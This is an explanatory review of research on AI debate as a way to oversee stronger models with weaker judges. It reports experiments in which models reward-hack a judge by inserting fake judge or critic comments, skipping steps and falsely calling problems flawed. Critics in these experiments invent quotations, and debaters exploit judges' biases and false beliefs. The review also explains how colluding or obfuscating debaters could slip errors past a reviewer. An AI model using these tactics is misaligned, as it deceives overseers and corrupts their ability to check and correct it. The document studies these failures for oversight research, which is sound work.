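A judge may be ignorant because she hasn't seen the evidence, like someone answering questions about a story she hasn't read. She may also see the evidence but be unable to assess it, like the code reviewer who reads a line without recognising its timing bug. The first kind of ignorance is easier to study, because researchers can give evidence to the debaters and withhold it from the judge.

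Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and argued for different digits, one right and one wrong. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if it did not.

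The successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge that a stroke of the 8 was missing. An opponent can correct an omission only if the rules let the opponent present the missing evidence.

Experiments with text at first gave mixed results. In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates, with debaters mostly from a university debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories the judge had not read, and the debaters could show her short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

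Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although they saw less of the story in debates (3.5%, compared with 5.8%). In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, but has to notice it first, and the judge has to pay attention. In 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument.

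With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy (78% and 80%). GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence, and as a consultant it defended wrong answers badly, which made it easier to catch. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and the researchers used the most persuasive one.

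| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. In a debate, greater skill helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side.

These judges did have one reliable source of information, since the debaters could not fake a verified quotation. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

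### Evidence the judge can see but not assess

Debate helped less when the judge could see everything the debaters could. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no document hidden from it. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage in reading tasks also weakens when the judge can see the passage. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from finding evidence for the judge, which helps little when the judge has all the material but misses an error in it, such as a bug in code.

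Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their version, a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees, so neither has to defend a position it considers wrong. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

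Each judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of two F₁ scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much debate raised the score. Its last two columns come from a review of correct verdicts and show how often the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
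|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but it remained significant. The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

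Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge on its own at recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage was not enough for debate to help.

The judges that benefited also treated the critic's opinion as a claim to check. The other two often only summarised what the proposer and critic had said. Those two checked more when there was no critic, so an extra opinion can apparently discourage a judge from checking for itself. It's hard to tell which of the two conditions matters more, because both held in three pairs and both failed in the other two. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

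In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the share of incorrect solutions the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving an incorrect solution does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the model for faulty work. The critic gave the judge something specific to look at, such as an input on which the program would fail.

A single critique gave almost all the benefit. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges that read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those that read the full debate. The back-and-forth central to Irving and colleagues' theory therefore added very little, though it might matter for questions that a judge can't settle in one step.

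The judges that benefited also scored within three points of the critic, so developers could have obtained nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly. A judge is more useful when the critic might lie, but Elasky and colleagues did not train the critic to win, so it had little incentive to lie.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Overseers often have opinions about the work they check, whereas people rarely have strong opinions about a story they have not read. The code reviewer, for example, might wrongly believe that the tests cover timing bugs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct such beliefs.

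They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably also believe that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when the policy actually restricted an existing market. About half the judges in each group started with a false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with no hidden document.

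Among human judges, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The contrast is less clear because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. If those judges had ignored the debate and flipped a coin, their accuracy would still have risen by about nine points. The percentages also suggest groups of only 80 to 90 people, so chance could explain the final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy.

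In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debaters did not know what their judge believed, so they couldn't tailor their arguments to correct or exploit the judge's particular mistakes. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, after every turn, the debaters could see how likely the judge thought each answer was. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. Carro and colleagues' results may therefore understate both how much debate can correct a judge's beliefs and how much it can exploit them.

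Debate did not reliably help AI judges. The table shows four of them, without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, whereas people were hearing them for the first time.

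The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with such a belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers had told these judges both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may depend partly on which instruction each model followed more closely.

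Using several judges helped people more than it helped AI systems. When the researchers combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies tended to conform when they discussed the case. In panels of three, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, though the researchers had also given those judges different personas. Extra reviewers probably help little if they all miss the same things.

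Debate may also make judges less overconfident. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, using judges who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus. Both groups were more accurate after debate. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate.

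### When the opinion comes from the AI system

Overseers often see a model's answer before they check it, which can influence how they interpret the evidence. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

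Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after this research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that when people found support for any of GPT-4's claims, they took it as support for its conclusion. Paying people for correct answers did not prevent this. Their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, so they did not accept everything blindly. But the main group was right only 74% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time by always agreeing with GPT-4.

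Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4, but the list did not make them more accurate. Another ten people did the research without any AI help and averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, though two others did very badly. A group of ten is too small to show whether seeing GPT-4's answers made people less accurate.

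These people could look up almost any fact they needed, so access to evidence wasn't their main problem. An opponent might have helped by directing them to the flaw in GPT-4's answer. An earlier experiment in the same paper offers some support for this. In that experiment, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. That half was more accurate than the other when the model's own answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers had not planned the comparison on questions the model got wrong, though they note that Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges.

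### Letting the AI systems settle their disagreement

A judge who can't tell which debater is right might do better if the debaters settle their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AI models look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The models stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model then gave the verdict.

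The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which the two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The results below are averages over two pairs of models, two weak judges and three sets of questions.

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

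Random guessing between the two answers would score 50%, so these judges seem to have learned almost nothing from debate about which side was right. They did better when they read the same models' independent arguments.

Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most. With one pair of models, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest of three judges but did about three points worse for the other two. Stronger judges could apparently learn something from the conflict between the debaters.

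However, the weak judges rarely decided anything themselves. Each pair of models reached agreement on at least 96% of its questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Nearly all the judge's mistakes therefore occurred when the models had agreed on a wrong answer. Always following the better of the two models would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution.

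The method depends on honest models, an assumption that Jiang and colleagues state. If both the assistant and its critic would benefit from hiding a timing bug, they could agree that the code is sound, and no dispute would alert the reviewer. Disagreement resolution helps a judge who knows very little get better answers, but it gives her little protection against models that try to mislead her.

### What the judge has to know

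A judge can resolve a dispute about something she doesn't understand if the debaters reduce it to something she can check. The code reviewer can't spot a timing bug by reading the code, but if a critic gave her a test that made two processes write to the same file at once, she would understand what it meant if the test failed. Similarly, the judge who can't count the primes below a million can check whether one number is prime.

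Checking a claim is also safer than trusting whoever makes it. Suppose a critic objects to 80 of 100 programs with timing bugs and, by mistake, to 20 of 100 sound ones. If the reviewer accepts every objection, she rejects 80 faulty programs and 20 sound ones. If she instead asks for a test of each objection, and the tests expose three in four of the bugs the critic found, she rejects 60 faulty programs and no sound ones. She catches fewer bugs, but a dishonest critic can no longer get sound programs rejected just by objecting to them. She must know that each test is genuine, as the judges in the reading experiments had to know that the quotations were.

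Not every dispute ends in a simple test. The assistant might reply that the two processes would never run at the same time in practice, and the reviewer may be unable to tell whether this is true. Irving and colleagues describe a similar problem with a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single inference, but it may involve concepts the judge has never heard of, such as "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". She may still follow the logic if the debaters agree on the premises. Otherwise they have to explain the concepts to her, which requires some idea of what she already knows.

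Debaters also need to know about the reviewer's false beliefs. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Irving and colleagues worry that that line may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. If the reviewer believes that the tests cover timing bugs, a critic's warning about one may seem pointless because she assumes a test would have caught it. The critic would first have to explain that no test runs the two processes together. A dishonest assistant that knew about her belief could exploit it by reminding her that every test passes.

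Finally, the reviewer has to recognise when a debate has not given her enough to decide. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it, so that a hard question doesn't have to end in a confident wrong answer. Judges can tell to some extent when they are right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, they were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. About a quarter of those confident verdicts were still wrong, and Michael and colleagues' judges were also overconfident when they felt at least 90% sure. The reviewer could reasonably refuse to approve code while a dispute about timing is unresolved, but only if she realises that she has not understood the dispute.

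## Whether debaters learn to exploit the judge's gaps

The language models in these debates had not learned from their judges' verdicts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in which each verdict becomes a reward. A model trained this way could learn to find real flaws in its opponent's work, and it could also learn which false claims a particular judge accepts.

### Debaters who are told about the judge

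A debater that is given information about the judge can use it without any training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described a judge to four models and let them choose which side to argue. The questions had no agreed answer, and most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time.

The researchers first asked the models for their views on 300 questions and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. For each question, they wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In one example, a model that put duty above retribution had to persuade a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

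When given a description of the judge's values, the models often switched to the judge's side. Without one, they rarely departed from their own views. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The models had been instructed to convince the judge, so switching was reasonable. The result shows that models can use a description of a judge's values, but not that they can work out those values, or what the judge knows, for themselves.

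Switching may have been a mistake, because all four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own views. Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

When both sides argued simultaneously, o3 had the highest overall rating (+111) and Gemini 2.0 Flash the lowest (−88). That gap implies that o3 should win about 76% of its debates with Gemini, and it won 80%. The researchers also rated each model separately when it argued for its own view and when it argued against it. Every model had a higher rating when it argued for its own view.

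Carro and colleagues take this to support the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description and had instructions to be objective. In simultaneous debates, about 85% of the time it gave the same answer to a question whichever debater argued for it. It may have shared the debaters' views on questions such as whether to take a bribe. If so, models that argued for their own views won because the judge already agreed with them, and models that switched sides had relied on a false description.

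### Styles that sway people in general

A debater may not need to know anything about an individual judge if most people have the same weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story.

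In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias in human judgment: leaning on first impressions (anchoring), fallacies, jargon or wordiness. The researchers gave each style to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, to separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, using one of the styles raised the share of judges who sided with a debater by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness, but none was statistically significant on its own. The wordy debaters also gave an extra supporting reason, so length may not explain their whole effect.

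The average probably overstates how much such styles usually matter. The researchers kept a debate only if the style had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, and they rewrote each failed debate until it passed. Training would select for successful styles in a similar way. But the researchers told the models which styles to use, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce them.

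Of the judges who could have identified which side had used a biasing style, only 30% did so correctly. Those who identified it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising the style may have protected them. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case.

Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. This fits the earlier finding that debate works best when it leads to something the judge can check. Only about half of all participants named the culprit. People who had learned so little about who was guilty from the debate may have been unusually open to persuasion by style.

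### Training against a weaker judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early experiment with an encouraging result. Models were trained to win debates about long reading passages by debating copies of themselves. This training made AI judges' answers more accurate, but training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. However, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment tested whether judges reached better verdicts, not whether a model learned to give better answers.

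*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tests the second question. A generator solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic reads the solution and responds. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which does not learn during training.

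The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator earns the fraction of votes it wins and the critic earns the rest, so if the generator wins six of the eight votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The generator and the critic can each reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

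The researchers compared this with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge sees only the solution, and with training that rewards correct answers directly. For the other two methods, they used correct answers only to measure progress. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that rate but soon exceeded it.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
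|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | Declined |
| Debate | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on correct answers, a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues consider this gain less important than what happened after accuracy peaked. Developers use an AI judge when they have no answer key, so with RLAIF they could easily train a model past its peak without noticing.

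The researchers also tracked the judge's own performance, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP incorrect ones, and rejects TN incorrect solutions and FN correct ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones has an MCC of 0.63. If it later accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the incorrect ones, its MCC falls to 0.20. It is still right 72% of the time, but it now rejects only 3 of the 30 incorrect solutions.

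During RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the generator's reward rose, as expected from judge hacking. During debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

### What the generator learned

The RLAIF generator learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The generator also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

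The generator can exploit the judge with these tricks without estimating what the judge would miss in a particular solution. It could use the same fake comment on every problem. This explanation fits another of the researchers' experiments, in which they trained on only a fifth of the problems and found that the skill of convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

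In debate, the generator's later solutions did not contain the fake comments, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. A critic can earn reward by exposing a trick, which makes the trick less rewarding for the generator. However, the researchers don't fully understand why debate protected the judge. They trained the debaters with a quarter of the usual learning rate and used only half of each batch to improve the generator's solutions. Slower training alone could delay judge hacking, though it is probably not the whole explanation, because debate reached a higher peak and stayed there after both players had apparently stopped improving.

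The researchers next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The RLAIF generator now hacked it very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more, raising the generator's accuracy nearly to its level in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Preliminary tests with the stronger judge found no benefit from the extra reply.

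In another test, the generator was instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and the generator reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. This is a mild test, since a tendency learned in training might be harder to override than an instruction in a prompt.

### Critics that mislead the judge

The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In most of the debate runs, the critic was told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end. A critic told to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

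Some of the critic's objections were useful, such as those pointing out steps the generator had skipped. Others were quibbles, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question.

In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, though the critic still used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. A limit can also keep out honest explanations. A critic might need more than 150 words to explain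 a timing bug to the code reviewer, who would first have to learn how two processes can interfere with each other.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept some dishonesty from the critic because, after training, developers would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a false objection does no harm if the generator still learns to give correct and honest answers.

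A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics, gives this view some support. The generator became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections and the judge rejected correct solutions more often. Both can happen because reinforcement learning can depend on how an attempt's reward compares with the rewards for other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a correct solution would receive a reward of 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.3. If a harsh critic reduces these to 0.3 and 0.1, training still favors the correct solution. If the critic wins every time, both receive 0 and the rewards no longer distinguish them, which may be what happened in the runs without a word limit.

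According to Kenton and colleagues, a key difference between the experiments is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems. Their model could already solve and judge most of them, which Kenton and colleagues think led the researchers to restrict its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, which still had a lot to learn in both roles. They did not test whether this is why their judge held up better. Their critic also took over when it had no word limit, so the word limits may matter as much as the difficulty.

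A further test shows how hard it can be to convey a correct judgment to a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately, this time using the correct answers. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from. The critic may also have been poor at predicting what information this judge needed, but the experiment did not test that.

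All these results concern problems with a single correct final answer. The researchers expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones when correctness is ambiguous or a matter of values. Debate training has not yet been tested on such problems.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A false argument can also survive because nobody in the debate can locate its flaw. Barnes described such arguments in 2020 and called them obfuscated. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras explain the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), using the question of whether a large number is prime.

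Suppose a number N is the product of two primes with 200 digits each. A computer can quickly show that N is not prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find the two factors in a reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. If N weren't prime, it would have a divisor between 2 and √N, so she splits that range into ten smaller ones and claims that none of them contains a divisor.

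Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob knows that N is not prime, but he has to guess which range to challenge, with a one-in-ten chance of being right. If Alice then splits that range into ten, he has to guess again. After three rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a thousand.

In the earlier example of counting the primes below a million, Bob could always work out which of Alice's figures was wrong. Irving and colleagues' proof assumes debaters who can do this for any question. Real debaters may be unable to, so the judge may hear a long argument in which every step looks sound, and an opponent who insists that it contains an error but can't say where. Siding with Alice lets her win with obfuscated arguments, while siding with Bob lets a dishonest Bob defeat any long, correct argument by making the same claim.

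The judge could settle this example by running the quick test, but many questions have no quick test. The coding assistant might argue that its program is safe by dividing the possible orders of events into thousands of cases. A critic might have good reason to suspect a timing bug, perhaps because the program sometimes crashes, without knowing which case contains it.

To solve this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace Bob with an estimator. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, as Alice did, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate it considers most wrong, and the debate continues from there until it reaches one that a person can check.

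Without finding the flaw, the estimator can give each of Alice's ten claims a probability of 90%, which is right on average because one of the ten is false. Alice could gain by pointing to a claim whose estimate is clearly wrong, but she doesn't know which claim is false either. She therefore no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw even she can't find.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, list three assumptions behind this result. One is stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not greatly change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion is true only if ten independent claims are all true. If each claim is 99% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 90% likely, it falls to about 35%. An honest prover could lose with such an argument because of slight doubts about each step. If any six of the ten claims were enough, the conclusion would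 be more than 99% likely in both cases. The method therefore requires true answers to have stable arguments.

The argument must also break down into claims that a person can check within a manageable number of steps. Finally, the estimator must respond as well as possible to the prover's strategy, so training has to produce a good estimator.

Guan and Hou tried to train an estimator, using small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages. They penalised it by the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is its estimate and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The scores fluctuated without steadily improving. In a sample debate, the estimates remained near 50%, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

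Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory do not guarantee that models will learn the intended behaviour. The warning is reasonable, but their experiment is a weak test of the method because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Prover-estimator debate still relies on a person to check the last claim correctly. Carro and colleagues, in their study of judges' prior beliefs, report that Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed in theory that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

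Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a debater can aim for them. Suppose a debate could end at any of 1,000 claims, and the judge is wrong about ten. If the final claim were chosen at random, she would be wrong 1% of the time. A dishonest debater who can steer the debate to one of those ten claims could win every time. If the judge's errors were random, no claim would be a reliably better target than another.

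Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't remove its blind spots. Kenton and colleagues' judge voted eight times on each solution, which reduced random variation in the reward, but all eight votes came from the same model.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could help. Suppose three code reviewers vote, and one misses timing bugs, another misses memory faults and the third misses security holes. Two of the three would catch each of these faults, so to get a fault past the vote, a dishonest assistant would need one that at least two reviewers miss.

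AI judges may resemble each other too much for this to work well. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues' AI panels, described earlier, did benefit from discussion when they combined different models.

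None of these experiments trained debaters against a jury, so they don't show whether a jury would resist judge hacking. Choosing the jury's members is also difficult. *SLMJury* suggests that judges with different weaknesses might gain more from voting together, but notes that selecting them requires knowing which cases each one gets wrong. Developers usually lack this information for work they cannot check themselves, which is where they most need a jury.
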